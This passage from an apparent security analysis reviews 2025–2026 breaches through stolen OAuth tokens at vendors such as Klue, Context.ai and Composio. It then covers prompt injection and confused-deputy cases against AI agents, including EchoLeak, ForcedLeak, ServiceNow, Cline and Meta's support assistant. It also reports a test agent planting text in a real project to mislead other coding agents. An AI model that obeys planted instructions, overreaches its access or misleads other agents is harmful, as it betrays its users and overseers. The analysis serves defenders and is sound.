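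Several victims are security companies. Besides Huntress and LastPass, they include Recorded Future, Tanium and HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay researchers for finding security flaws. HackerOne's *Security Advisory* and the other companies' statements report no damage to their products. The breaches suggest that a customer's security expertise does not protect a token held by a vendor, and it would be unfair to call these companies careless. Klue's chief executive, whose company kept all those tokens in one place, made a similar point when he said that "a single compromise can ripple across many organizations" (quoted in Nichols, 2026, *Klue hack leads to customer data breach*).

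On 16 June, a group calling itself Icarus began emailing Huntress employees, giving them 48 hours to get in touch. On 22 June, it published data from Huntress and several other companies.

Klue told its customers that it was in contact with Icarus, which said it was deleting the stolen data. Klue also said that a second group had obtained some of the data through a mistake by Icarus's operator. The second group began demanding money from the same companies, and Icarus asked Klue to tell its customers not to pay that group. The second group alleged that Klue had paid Icarus, but TechCrunch, which obtained Klue's message, could not verify this.

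Klue was worth attacking because it held access to many companies' data. Icarus created a similar target by gathering their records into one collection, and a single mistake exposed part of it to another thief. A victim that persuades one group to delete its data therefore cannot be sure that no copy remains.

### What the victim counts measure

Readers of the coverage will find very different figures for the same breach. Most of the differences come from what people were counting.

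| Breach | Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | About 700 | Organisations potentially affected | Press reports |
| Drift | 22 | Companies that had confirmed an impact by early September 2025 | The Hacker News |
| Anodot | More than a dozen | Companies hit by data theft | teiss |
| Anodot | "Dozens of companies" | Companies the attackers say they robbed | ShinyHunters, as reported by AlgeriaTech |
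| Klue | Hundreds | Organisations that use the product | Datadog |
| Klue | About two dozen | Companies that had confirmed a compromise by late June 2026 | SecurityWeek's *More Klue Breach Victims Identified as Hackers Get Hacked* |
| Klue | 195 | Customers the second extortion group says were affected | The group's website, as reported by The Next Web |

The broadest defensible count includes every customer whose tokens the intruder could have taken. It is fairly easy to produce, because the vendor knows who its customers are, and it shows how much was at risk, but it overstates the harm. SecurityWeek gives the example of Autodesk, a Klue customer that might not use the Salesforce integration and was not affected. Google's advice to treat every token in Drift as compromised was a sensible precaution but not a finding that someone had used every token.

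Counting the instances an intruder entered would be more informative, but it requires each customer's logs. Huntress had to obtain query records from both Salesforce and Gong before it could say what had happened, and it warned other victims that some services do not make such logs readily available. A company without logs may never learn whether an intruder entered its instance.

The count of confirmed thefts is the most reliable figure and almost certainly the lowest, because it depends on companies' willingness to disclose them. Some companies tell only their customers. SecurityWeek, for example, found one Klue victim's notice behind a login page. Others find out late. Klue's alert of 13 June went to all customers without identifying those affected. Recorded Future confirmed its own loss on 17 June. ControlUp's *Klue Third-Party Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reproduces a message of 26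 June telling customers that the company had learned of the access earlier that day, so a count made in the first week would have missed ControlUp.

Attackers' claims are the hardest to assess. Extortionists benefit from a long list of victims because it makes each company on it more anxious. Their claims can also gain authority as they are repeated. The figure of 195 affected Klue customers came from the second group's website. The Next Web attributed it to that group, but SecurityWeek wrote only that the incident "allegedly" affected 195 customers, without saying who alleged it. The number is possible, since Klue has hundreds of customers. But Icarus reportedly believed that the second group held only samples from some of the victims, so even the group's own data may not support its list.

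The size and labels of a leak can also mislead. Huntress's leaked data included a file whose name suggested it held records from Stripe, the payments company. Huntress had installed a Stripe integration but never used it, and the file held little more than dates.

The figure of about 700 for Drift needs the same care. Reports at the time said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, while TechRadar, writing about the wider run of attacks on Salesforce customers, mentions "up to 700 victims". The first is a minimum number of organisations that may have been affected, and the second is a maximum number of victims. Dividing the 22 confirmed companies by 700 therefore doesn't show that 3% of the intended victims lost data, and the result shouldn't be compared with the share for Klue, because nobody has established that the larger figures measure the same thing.

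Sources can differ on what counts as a "victim." The Next Web lists Gong among the companies that confirmed they were affected by the Klue breach. Gong describes itself as a platform through which the intruder reached some of its customers' data, and says its products and systems were not directly breached. A careful count would separate the platforms from the customers whose records were taken.

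A threat model should use the number of customers exposed to measure the potential harm from a vendor's breach. Confirmed thefts give only a minimum estimate of the harm done. "Hundreds of victims" is a fair description of the Drift breach if it means organisations whose data was at risk. For Anodot and Klue, public evidence supports a count of dozens of theft victims at most.

### Who carried out the attacks

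Security companies each have their own system for naming intruders, and the names do not always match. Google calls the Drift intruder UNC6395 and the telephone callers of 2025 UNC6040. "UNC" is short for "uncategorised", and Google uses it for activity that its analysts think belongs together but have not tied to an established group. The two separate labels mean Google had not concluded that the same people were responsible for both.

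Microsoft discusses the telephone calls and the breaches of Drift, Gainsight and Klue in one article, as campaigns with overlapping methods "commonly associated with ShinyHunters". That wording leaves open the possibility that several groups were responsible. TechRadar's report on the article goes further and attributes the break-ins to ShinyHunters itself.

Microsoft uses a separate label, Storm-3138, for the Klue attacker, while Huntress has "high confidence" that Icarus was responsible. Huntress based this on the contact address in the extortion emails, which matched the one on Icarus's website. The data that Icarus later published also matched what Huntress knew it had lost.

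That evidence proves who had the data and was asking for money, but not quite who broke in, because stolen data changes hands, as Klue's customers soon found out. Icarus is still the likely intruder because of the timing. On 12 June, while Klue was still dealing with the breach, Icarus wrote on its website that readers should expect big corporations on its list. A buyer would have had very little time to acquire the data and advertise it. ReliaQuest, which published its analysis before Icarus claimed the breach, did not blame any particular group.

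The dispute matters to defenders mainly because a few arrests might end the breaches if one skilled gang were behind them all. ReliaQuest thought otherwise and called the method "repeatable, effective, and now widely adopted". The behaviour of Icarus fits this view. The group had been active only since late April, sent its victims the wrong contact address, and apparently lost control of what it had stolen. None of that suggests exceptional skill, although the Drift intruder's months inside Salesloft's GitHub account do suggest patience. A company that holds many customers' tokens should probably plan for both patient attackers and less skilled ones.

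### Whether the platforms were blameless

The argument that these attacks carry over to AI agents depends on intruders having used stolen credentials, not a flaw in the platform. The companies involved have repeatedly said that this is what happened. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2026) states that the Klue incident "does not arise from a vulnerability within the Salesforce platform". Larsen and colleagues wrote much the same about Salesforce and Drift, as did Snowflake about Anodot and Microsoft about the series of attacks on Salesforce customers.

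All of these companies have commercial interests to protect. Salesforce and Snowflake would lose business if customers blamed them. Google runs one of the platforms that the Drift intruder entered, and its advisory states just as firmly that nobody had compromised Google Workspace. Microsoft issues tokens of this kind for its own services, and its article promotes a monitoring product that the company improved in consultation with Salesforce.

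Companies further down the chain made similar statements. According to SecurityWeek (2025), Salesloft said that the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift, since it began with Salesloft's GitHub account. Gong denied a direct breach, and Klue's customers reported that their products were safe. Each statement may well be accurate, but if they all are, hardly any product involved in this large theft had a flaw. This suggests that the companies are using "vulnerability" in a very narrow sense.

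The claim holds up well if it refers only to programming errors that let someone get around the platform's checks. Some of the evidence comes from companies with no stake in Salesforce's reputation. Klue had good reason to share the blame with Salesforce, yet it traced the theft to code that an intruder had added to Klue's own service. Datadog examined Salesforce logs and found that some of the intruder's requests had failed because the account lacked permission to read the requested table. The platform was still limiting the intruder to what Klue's token allowed.

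The claim is much weaker if "flaw" includes poor design, of which Salesforce's old default settings are only one example. Larsen and colleagues found that some of the requests in the Drift campaign came through Tor, a network that hides where traffic originates. A sales tool has no obvious reason to fetch its customers' records through Tor, but Salesforce accepted the requests. Salesforce later addressed this weakness by changing its own platform rules to require that partners use only approved network addresses.

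Salesforce could answer that such a rule offers limited protection, because an intruder inside the vendor's systems can send requests from the vendor's own addresses. At Klue, the suspicious activity did come from the integration service. The theft took place a month after Salesforce's deadline for the new rules, though it is unclear whether Klue's application already followed them. Salesforce also deserves credit for raising the alarm. Its monitoring detected the activity Klue had missed within about a day, whereas the Drift thefts had gone on for at least ten days.

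The claim therefore supports the comparison with agents if "flaw" means a programming error. But Salesforce's rules also affected what a thief could do with the tokens in the Drift breach. Salesforce has since tightened those rules, so a thief may be able to do less with the same tokens today.

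## AI agent services that hold their users' tokens

Companies that run AI agents often store their users' tokens, as Salesloft and Klue did. In spring 2026, intruders broke into two such companies, Context.ai and Composio. Context.ai, which ran a workspace where agents helped people make documents and presentations, thinks the intruder probably took users' tokens. Composio, which supplies other companies' agents with ready-made connections to outside services, has confirmed that some of its users' tokens leaked.

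### Context.ai and Vercel

Context.ai launched its AI Office Suite in June 2025 as a consumer product that individuals could sign up for. According to the company's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), users could let the suite's agents act in their other applications. This feature relied on another company's service, which Context.ai has not named.

In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and closed the environment, which also ended its consumer product. Context.ai did not learn until April that the intruder had "also likely" taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of the product's users. It learned this after receiving information from Vercel, a company that hosts websites and web applications and had also been breached.

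Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one of those users was a Vercel employee who had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai added that Vercel's settings appeared to have let an employee grant such broad access to the company's Google Workspace.

Vercel (2026) reports that the intruder then used the access gained through Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and through that the employee's Vercel account. From there the intruder entered a Vercel environment and read some customers' environment variables. These are settings that a hosted program loads when it runs, and they often include keys to databases and payment services. Customers can mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody can read it back, and Vercel said it had no evidence that the intruder accessed those (The Hacker News, 2026). Vercel had encrypted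 the other variables too, but its systems could decrypt them, and the intruder had enough access to do so.

The intruder had therefore gone through two stores of other people's credentials, first Context.ai's and then Vercel's. Vercel's customers had to replace their keys because of a break-in at Context.ai, a company they may never have heard of. Vercel initially contacted a "limited subset" of customers, later found a few more accounts, and closed the incident on 16 October without publishing a total. It also warned that the breach of Context.ai's Google application might affect "hundreds of users across many organizations".

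Neither company has explained how the intruder got from an OAuth token, which usually lets an application read mail or files, to control of the whole account. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) notes that the route from the Workspace account into Vercel's internal systems is also undisclosed.

### How the intruder got into Context.ai

The best-known explanation comes from an outside firm, Hudson Rock, which sells intelligence drawn from data stolen by infostealers. Infostealers are malware that copies saved passwords and login data from a computer and sends them to criminals. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* reports that one infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February 2026, after the employee looked for cheats for the game Roblox. Hudson Rock called it "highly probable" that this infection gave the intruder a way in.

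Hudson Rock's main reason is that its database contained no other infection at Context.ai. This is some evidence, but the database won't contain every infection, and the intruder may not have needed one. The stolen logins it lists include Google Workspace and several developer services but not Amazon's cloud, where Context.ai found the intruder. Hudson Rock also accepted that ShinyHunters was responsible. Someone using that name had offered the data for $2 million, but The Hacker News reported that an analyst at Google thought the seller was probably an impostor.

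Neither company mentions an infostealer in its statement, but Trend Micro labels the infection "confirmed" and cites Context.ai's statement as one of its sources. Trend Micro first dated the start of the intrusion to June 2024, then corrected this to February 2026. TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise'* reports that Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, later said the attacker had been active beyond Context.ai and that intelligence pointed to malware distributed to find valuable tokens. This makes Hudson Rock's explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

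Reports differ on what the employee had connected. Context.ai refers to a sign-up for the Office Suite, while the security company OX Security, cited by The Hacker News, traced the access to Context.ai's browser extension. Both reports could be true if the employee used the same work account for the suite and the extension.

### Work accounts on consumer products

The Vercel employee did much the same thing as Dana did with the forecasting tool, so this habit is older than AI agents. Unlike the forecasting tool, Context.ai's suite was designed for individuals. Context.ai's separate product for companies runs on the customer's own systems, and Context.ai says the breach did not affect it. An employee who signed up alone got the version that kept users' tokens in Context.ai's cloud.

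When employees sign up for a service on their own, it is also harder for a warning to reach their employer's security team. In March, Context.ai did not know that tokens had been taken, so it had no reason to warn the suite's users. If it had known, it would probably have written to the individual account holders, and Vercel's security team would have depended on a colleague to forward the message. Context.ai later discovered the loss with the help of information from Vercel.

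Much of the commentary blamed the "Allow All" grant. SpecterOps' *The Vercel Breach Explains Why Identity Attack Path Management Can’t Wait* (2026) accepts that criticism but considers it too narrow, because the grant was only one link in the chain of connections that caused the harm. SpecterOps is a security vendor that promotes the analysis of such chains, but its point is fair. A narrower grant might have prevented the intruder from taking over the account. The breach also depended on somebody storing the token where an intruder could reach it, and on Vercel letting an employee's account lead to customers' keys.

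Vercel's administrators were probably in the best position to break the attack chain, because a restriction in Google Workspace would have applied to every employee and every new tool, including tools the security team didn't know about.

Such restrictions don't control which account an employee uses. Claude's connectors link Anthropic's assistant to outside systems, and Bold Security, another security company, found that a mix-up between accounts could send company data to an employee's personal account. An administrator chooses which connectors the organisation may use, but security teams can rarely see the connections or the data passing through them.

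### Composio, May 2026

A company that builds an agent has to connect it to the services its users use, perhaps Gmail for one and Jira for another. Writing each connection takes work, so many developers use a broker such as Composio. Composio's customers are developers, and the accounts it connects belong to the developers' users.

Composio (2026) disclosed on 21 May that an intruder had got into its internal systems. Its bulletin lists the connections that leaked:

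| Service | Leaked connections |
|---|---|
| GitHub | 5,001 |
| Gmail | 12 |
| Strava | 5 |
| Jira | 2 |
| 22 other services | 1 each |

Many of the single connections belonged to Composio's own test accounts. The list adds up to 5,042 connections, which the company put at about 0.3% of its active total. Composio must therefore have had between 1.4 and 2 million active connections, depending on how it rounded the percentage.

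The intruder probably also had access to a temporary store of 5,241 API keys, which are fixed strings that customers' programs used, like passwords, to log in to Composio. Until the breach, a customer could choose to have Composio return users' access tokens in readable form, so a thief with that customer's key might have been able to request them too. Composio now hides the tokens whatever the customer chooses.

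The intruder obtained some Composio employees' Gmail tokens and used them to get into other systems that let people log in through a link sent by email. A token that can read a mailbox may therefore give access to accounts that its owner never connected to anything. Composio advised others to turn off such logins.

#### Cutting off the access

Composio broadened its advice over several days. At first it described a problem with GitHub tokens and revoked all of them, including those it had no reason to think were stolen. On 23 May it told customers to replace their API keys, and later that day it recommended asking all their users to revoke any access granted through Composio. That night it began deleting every API key created before late on 22 May, which broke any product still using one.

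Composio revoked what tokens it could for roughly 100 kinds of connection, but it could not revoke every credential. Google, for example, refuses revocation requests for some applications that an administrator has approved for a whole organisation, so the administrator has to remove them. Many users had also connected a service by pasting in their own API key, and for most services only the user could cancel that key. Composio asked more than 50 providers to look for exposed credentials and cancel them.

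Deleting a connection in Composio did not necessarily cancel the token either. It could remove Composio's copy while leaving the thief's copy valid. Composio told customers to use a separate revocation function, which sends a cancellation request to the service that issued the token.

#### What Composio's customers did

Mintlify, which makes software for publishing technical documentation, used Composio for its Slack agent and a workflow product. It disabled those features, revoked its credentials with Composio, tried to revoke its customers' credentials, and ended the integrations. It found no sign of an intruder in its own systems. Mintlify handled GitHub and GitLab connections itself, so none of its customers' tokens were in the largest group stolen.

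Hyperagent was another Composio customer. Its *Composio Security Incident* (2026) says that Composio told the company on the night of 21 May that the breach had affected a small number of Hyperagent customers' GitHub tokens. Hyperagent notified those customers the next day. On 23 May it found more unusual activity in its own Composio account, and Composio could no longer rule out that other tokens had been exposed. Hyperagent then switched off every connection that ran through Composio and advised users to treat all of those tokens as potentially exposed.

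Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation* describes a faster reversal. Composio's first message said the breach had not affected Hatz, but late on 23 May Composio recommended that everyone replace their keys and reset their connected accounts. Hatz disabled its Composio integrations and revoked keys where it could.

These users were one step further from the breach than Klue's customers. Someone who connected GitHub to Hyperagent had chosen Hyperagent, but Hyperagent had chosen Composio, and neither the user nor GitHub had much say in where the token ended up. Each additional company also had to pass on the warning about the breach.

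While its investigation continued, Composio declined to say whether the intruder had read anyone's mail or project data. Hyperagent had no confirmation that anyone had misused its users' tokens. The bulletins show that thousands of credentials leaked, but they don't establish whether many people lost data.

Even so, the confirmed loss was only 0.3% of what Composio held. Its customers faced the same disruption as if everything had been stolen. An intruder who gets into a broker does not always get every token, but the broker may have to act as if that had happened.

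### Stolen Claude sessions

In August 2026, Anthropic began signing some people out of Claude because infostealers had copied their login sessions. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*, explains that after a login, the site gives the browser a cookie so that the user doesn't have to log in again at every click. Like a bearer token, the cookie works for anyone who has a copy.

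Malware on users' own computers took these sessions along with whatever else it found, and nobody had broken into Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the malware had nothing to do with Claude. *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the company telling victims that "a bad actor" had begun picking Claude sessions out of the stolen data. Some users saw their usage allowance refill and then run out while they weren't using Claude.

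Anthropic signed out the stolen sessions, removed saved payment cards and refunded unauthorised charges. It warned that these steps would not remove the malware, which could copy the next session as soon as the user logged back in.

The documented harm was lost usage and money. If a user had connected mail or files to Claude, a thief inside the session might also have been able to ask Claude to read them without holding the mail token, but that is an inference about what a session permits. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026), published in September, still described consumed usage and additional charges. OECD's *Infostealer Malware Hijacks Anthropic Claude AI Sessions, Causing Financial Harm* (2026) does list "privacy breaches", but that summary is software-generated, and the parts of Anthropic's notice that Zorz and Paganini quote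 mention none.

#### How many AI tokens are in circulation

Okta, a company that sells login and identity software, examined a collection of stolen data that criminals released free on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. It came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta searched it for tokens that keep people logged in to AI services, and counted how many had not yet expired on the day of the release. The six largest counts were:

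| Provider | Different tokens | Unexpired | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 |
| Gamma | 160 | 131 | 154 |
| Notion | 90 | 79 | 86 |

Google, Microsoft and Amazon (the first, second and fourth rows) each use one login for all their services, so most of the people counted in those rows may never have used the company's AI products. Okta's conclusion that most of the machines held AI-related tokens appears to rely on counting every Google login. Anthropic's tokens were on about 7% of machines. OpenAI is not in the table because Okta counted its tokens separately, in a group of 2,937 encrypted tokens that came mostly from OpenAI. A thief can use such a token without decrypting it.

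Of the 561 Anthropic tokens, 164 (29%) had not expired. That is the most that could still have worked, because a service can cancel a session before its expiry date and an employer can restrict logins to known network addresses. Criminals gave the collection away as advertising, so a thief could get these tokens without paying, but a free sample can't be used to estimate what share of all infected computers hold a Claude session.

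#### Why thieves want them

Access to strong models is expensive, and a thief can use stolen access or resell it. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes a reseller, Poison Claude, that passed customers' prompts to Anthropic and had nearly 900 active users. Not all such resellers depend on stolen accounts, and some services pool free credits from fake registrations, but they show that people will buy resold access.

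A stolen API key can cost its owner far more than a drained subscription. Thieves used one to consume about $600,000 in AI credits at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (The Hacker News, *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000*, 2026). A later campaign against METR failed to reach internal data. Okta mentions another organisation that lost nearly $1 million. Okta also found that 24 API keys for AI services in the August collection still worked.

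Agent services also store the API keys used to pay for the models their agents run on. *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a breach at OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, may have exposed keys belonging to 1.4% of its users. In November, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) described a series of break-ins in which hackers collected AI access tokens to use models at other people's expense.

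An agent service may hold a token for a user's mail or source code, as at Context.ai and Composio, and theft of that token threatens the user's data. It may also hold a key that bills model use to the user. The main risk if that key is stolen is unwanted charges, which a spending limit can reduce, but the limit does not protect data exposed by a stolen token.

### Whether these were agent breaches

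Arcade attributes the failure at Context.ai to the decades-old practice of token custody, made worse by long-lived tokens with broad scopes, and not to prompt injection or a flaw in a language model or in MCP. Arcade sells a competing way to connect agents to services, but the known facts support its description. No published account says that the intruder at Context.ai deceived a model, and the people who stole Claude sessions did not need to.

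The OECD's monitor, however, classed the Claude thefts as an AI incident because they involved an AI system. That standard might cover the theft of any product that contains AI. Vercel's chief executive and Composio both suspected that AI had helped their attackers. This is a third reason people call such cases AI breaches, and it concerns the attacker's tools rather than the victim's product.

Most of the theft at Context.ai and Drift would have happened the same way if neither product had been an agent. This matters for threat models because training the agents to ignore malicious instructions would not have protected anyone.

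The breadth of permission is more likely to depend on the product being an agent. A product that promises to carry out whatever the user asks has a reason to request access to everything, and "Allow All" seems less odd from an agent than from a calendar application. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security, quoted by The Hacker News, argued that none of this needed a new AI technique, but that agents make it worse because their makers hold many broad grants and are usually young companies without mature security programmes.

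One employee's choice is weak evidence for a general rule, and the thieves in the Klue breach also exported everything they could reach at Huntress, with no agent involved. The number of services is stronger evidence. Klue used its customers' tokens for nine services, whereas Composio had to revoke tokens for about a hundred, because an agent may need to work with any of them.

Employees signed up individually partly because of what the product does. They have always connected tools without asking, but an assistant that works across their mail and files gives them a reason to connect their most valuable accounts first. Claude sessions had resale value because access to the model costs money, so thieves would have wanted them even if Claude had never been able to use tools.

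The argument about agents needs the premise that agent services protect their tokens no better than other vendors do, and these cases give it some support. At Context.ai, a stolen token apparently worked for someone other than the company it was issued to and gave wider access to an account than it should have. Examples from two companies can't establish how the rest of the industry stores its tokens, but they show that agent services as a class had not already solved the problem.

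According to Composio, an intruder first got into an internal "agentic tool" that monitored the company's systems and reported failed connections, then used it to reach the systems that repair connections automatically. Composio has not said whether the intruder misled a model inside the tool or exploited an ordinary bug in the software around it, which makes this breach harder to classify than the others. If the intruder misled a model, the theft of 5,001 GitHub tokens began with an agent misusing access it was supposed to have.

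## Agents misled into misusing access they rightly hold

The intruder at Composio first got into an internal tool that was authorized to reach the systems that repair customers' connections. If the intruder misled a model inside the tool, this was an instance of the confused deputy problem, which is decades older than language models. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for a person who lacks that authority.

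### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to the system directory where they were stored. The same directory held the company's billing records.

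One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write the debugging notes. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that file, but not whether the customer could. The notes overwrote Tymshare's billing information.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the notes was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became dangerous only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. He blamed the fault on the compiler having authority "stemming from two sources", the customer and Tymshare, with no way to specify which authority it was using for a given file.

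Tymshare's first repair let a program choose between its two authorities before it opened a file, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry the permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of typing its name, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

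### Prompt injection as a modern case

Suppose that Dana's agent can read her mail and her company's customer database. A stranger can't open the database but can send Dana an email. If the agent reads the email and follows an instruction in it, the stranger gets the use of Dana's authority, much as the customer got the use of Tymshare's. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never deals with the agent directly. (In direct prompt injection, the agent's own user tries to override its rules.)

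Models are easy to confuse in this way because they have no separate channel for instructions, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The developer's rules, Dana's request and the stranger's email all reach the model as one run of text, from which it predicts what comes next. Developers can label the email as data and train the model to give such text less weight, but they are adding a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have.

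Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models tell speakers apart more by the style of a text than by the labels that mark who wrote it, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Changing the style of the text without changing its meaning cut the average success rate of their attacks from 61% to 10%. Those attacks aimed to make models break their own rules rather than misuse a connector, but an agent that recognises its user by style has the same weakness.

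David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable" deputy. Tymshare could have fixed its compiler by changing how programs refer to files. Nobody has an equivalent fix for a model, so he advises companies to reduce the likelihood of misuse and the damage it can do, and to avoid using a model where they can't accept the remaining risk.

An ordinary programming mistake can also make an agent a confused deputy. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found such a mistake in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant did not check whether a click had come from the user, so another browser extension could get it to read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. A proper check would fix this flaw, as it would have fixed the compiler's.

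### How this differs from a stolen token

Salesforce customers were exposed to both kinds of attack within a few weeks. In August 2025, the Drift intruder was copying their records with stolen tokens. By 8 September, Salesforce had fixed ForcedLeak, a flaw Noma Security had found in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, attackers could have used indirect prompt injection to steal sensitive customer records. The flaw became public on 25 September, and no theft through it is publicly known.

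In the Drift breach, a thief took the tokens from their rightful holder and sent some requests through the Tor network. In an attack using ForcedLeak, the credential would have stayed with Salesforce's own agent, which would have read the records as it routinely did. Tying the token to a secret key or accepting requests only from approved network addresses would not prevent this, because the rightful holder would be making the request from its usual network address.

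Revocation also leaves more of the problem in place when an agent has been misled. When Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens, they ended the thief's access to Salesforce records. Revoking a misled agent's token would also stop the loss, but the planted text would still be in the record. It could mislead the same agent again once someone reconnected the agent, or mislead a different agent that read the record.

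Salesforce's response fits this account. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that the company stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses and regained control of an expired domain that attackers could have exploited. Salesforce also advised customers to check existing sales leads for unusual submissions. The address restriction makes it harder to get data out through a misled agent, though it doesn't prevent the agent from being misled.

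Planting text also gives the attacker less control than stealing tokens. A thief with Klue's tokens could run any query they allowed until someone intervened. An attacker who plants text needs an agent to read it, follow it, have access to something valuable and be able to send the result somewhere the attacker can see.

### Flaws that researchers found before any known theft

EchoLeak, which became public in June 2025, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail and documents. Researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could email an employee and cause Copilot to send back internal data, without the employee clicking anything. The attack got past several defences, including a Microsoft filter built to catch prompt injection.

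Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no known exploitation against customers. In the subtitle of *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, "real-world" refers to a product that companies were using, not to any victims. The flaw's severity scores can be misread in the same way, because they measure what it could have allowed. Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

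The closest match to Hardy's story is a case involving ServiceNow, which makes software that companies use to manage internal requests. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* describes tests by the security company AppOmni in which a user with few privileges put instructions into a data field. An agent working for a more privileged user later read the field and followed the instructions. It could also recruit more powerful agents, and together they could open restricted records or change data. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on.

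ServiceNow replied that agents were meant to find and call on one another, and it clarified its documentation. It patched a separate flaw that let outsiders impersonate users, and said it had no evidence that this flaw had been exploited. The problem with the agents resembles the one at Tymshare. Each agent did what its designers intended, but combining their permissions caused the trouble.

Willison has recorded many similar findings in 2026, including these:

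| Month | Product | What researchers got it to do | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Superhuman's AI mail assistant | Send an outsider the contents of dozens of sensitive emails | Fixed |
| March | Snowflake's Cortex agent | Run an attacker's program | Fixed |
| July | Claude's chat assistant | Reveal a user's name, home city and employer | Anthropic closed the route |
| July | Copilot in Microsoft Word | Alter documents and copy the planted text into new ones | No complete fix 144 days after the report to Microsoft |

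The finding about Word is the most worrying for a threat model because each altered document can mislead the next person's assistant, even if the original is gone. Google could stop the 2017 Google Docs worm by revoking one application's access, but there is no equivalent central way to disable text planted in documents.

### Attacks on real victims

Two cases from 2026 did affect real people, though neither is a textbook example.

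Cline, which makes a coding agent, used a separate AI agent to sort the bug reports that anyone could post on its public GitHub page. Security researcher Adnan Khan found that text in a report could make this agent run commands. The agent had no access to the credentials that Cline used to publish new versions, but its job shared stored files with the publishing job, and an attacker could use those files to reach the credentials. Khan told Cline, which did not act promptly. According to Willison, an anonymous attacker then exploited the weakness and published a tampered version of the coding agent. The tampered version installed OpenClaw on users' computers but did nothing more dangerous.

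Misleading an agent can therefore be a step towards stealing credentials. The attacker got in through the sorting agent but needed a publishing credential to reach Cline's users. A threat model that lists misled agents and stolen credentials separately could miss how one leads to the other. Cline had followed good practice by restricting the agent's credentials, but the restriction failed because two jobs relied on the same files.

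In the other case, hackers asked Meta's AI support assistant for access to high-profile Instagram accounts, and it complied. Willison found the story hard to believe until several sources had verified it. He doubts that it counts as prompt injection, because the hackers were the assistant's users and didn't need to hide text in anything. It is still a clear case of a confused deputy, because Meta had given the assistant authority to change who controlled an account, and the assistant used it for people with no right to the accounts.

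Criminals are also planting text for agents to find. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. The text doesn't show that any agent paid. Google scanned an archive of the public web several times and saw malicious cases rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. That increase doesn't show how common such pages are, and SecurityWeek reported that Google's researchers judged the attempts fairly unsophisticated. Neither Google nor Forcepoint, a security company that ran its own search, found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. But Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which suggested to its researchers that someone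 was supplying tools. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August criminals were developing tools for indirect injection.

In one episode, the attacker was itself an AI agent. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran hacking tests on models with live internet access and some safeguards switched off. One agent mistook a real software project for part of its exercise and, among other things, planted text in it to mislead other coding agents. The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no harm.

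### Why there are so few confirmed cases

In May 2026, Willison was still waiting for the major agent security disaster he had predicted for that year. By then, attackers using stolen tokens had breached dozens of companies. This difference has at least three possible explanations, each with different implications for defenders.

Stolen tokens may be easier to use than text planted for an agent to read. A token works every time until someone revokes it, whereas planted text works only some of the time and returns only what the agent sends. A criminal who wants records in bulk has little reason to plant text while vendors keep losing tokens. If this is the main reason attackers use stolen tokens instead, better protection for tokens would push some of them towards misleading agents.

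Another possibility is that attacks happen and nobody notices. A demonstration called ShadowLeak got ChatGPT's research agent to send inbox data from a connected test Gmail account to an outside address. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in their controlled tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request left from the AI service, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no record of it. A company that lost data this way would see, at most, an agent reading mail it was allowed to read.

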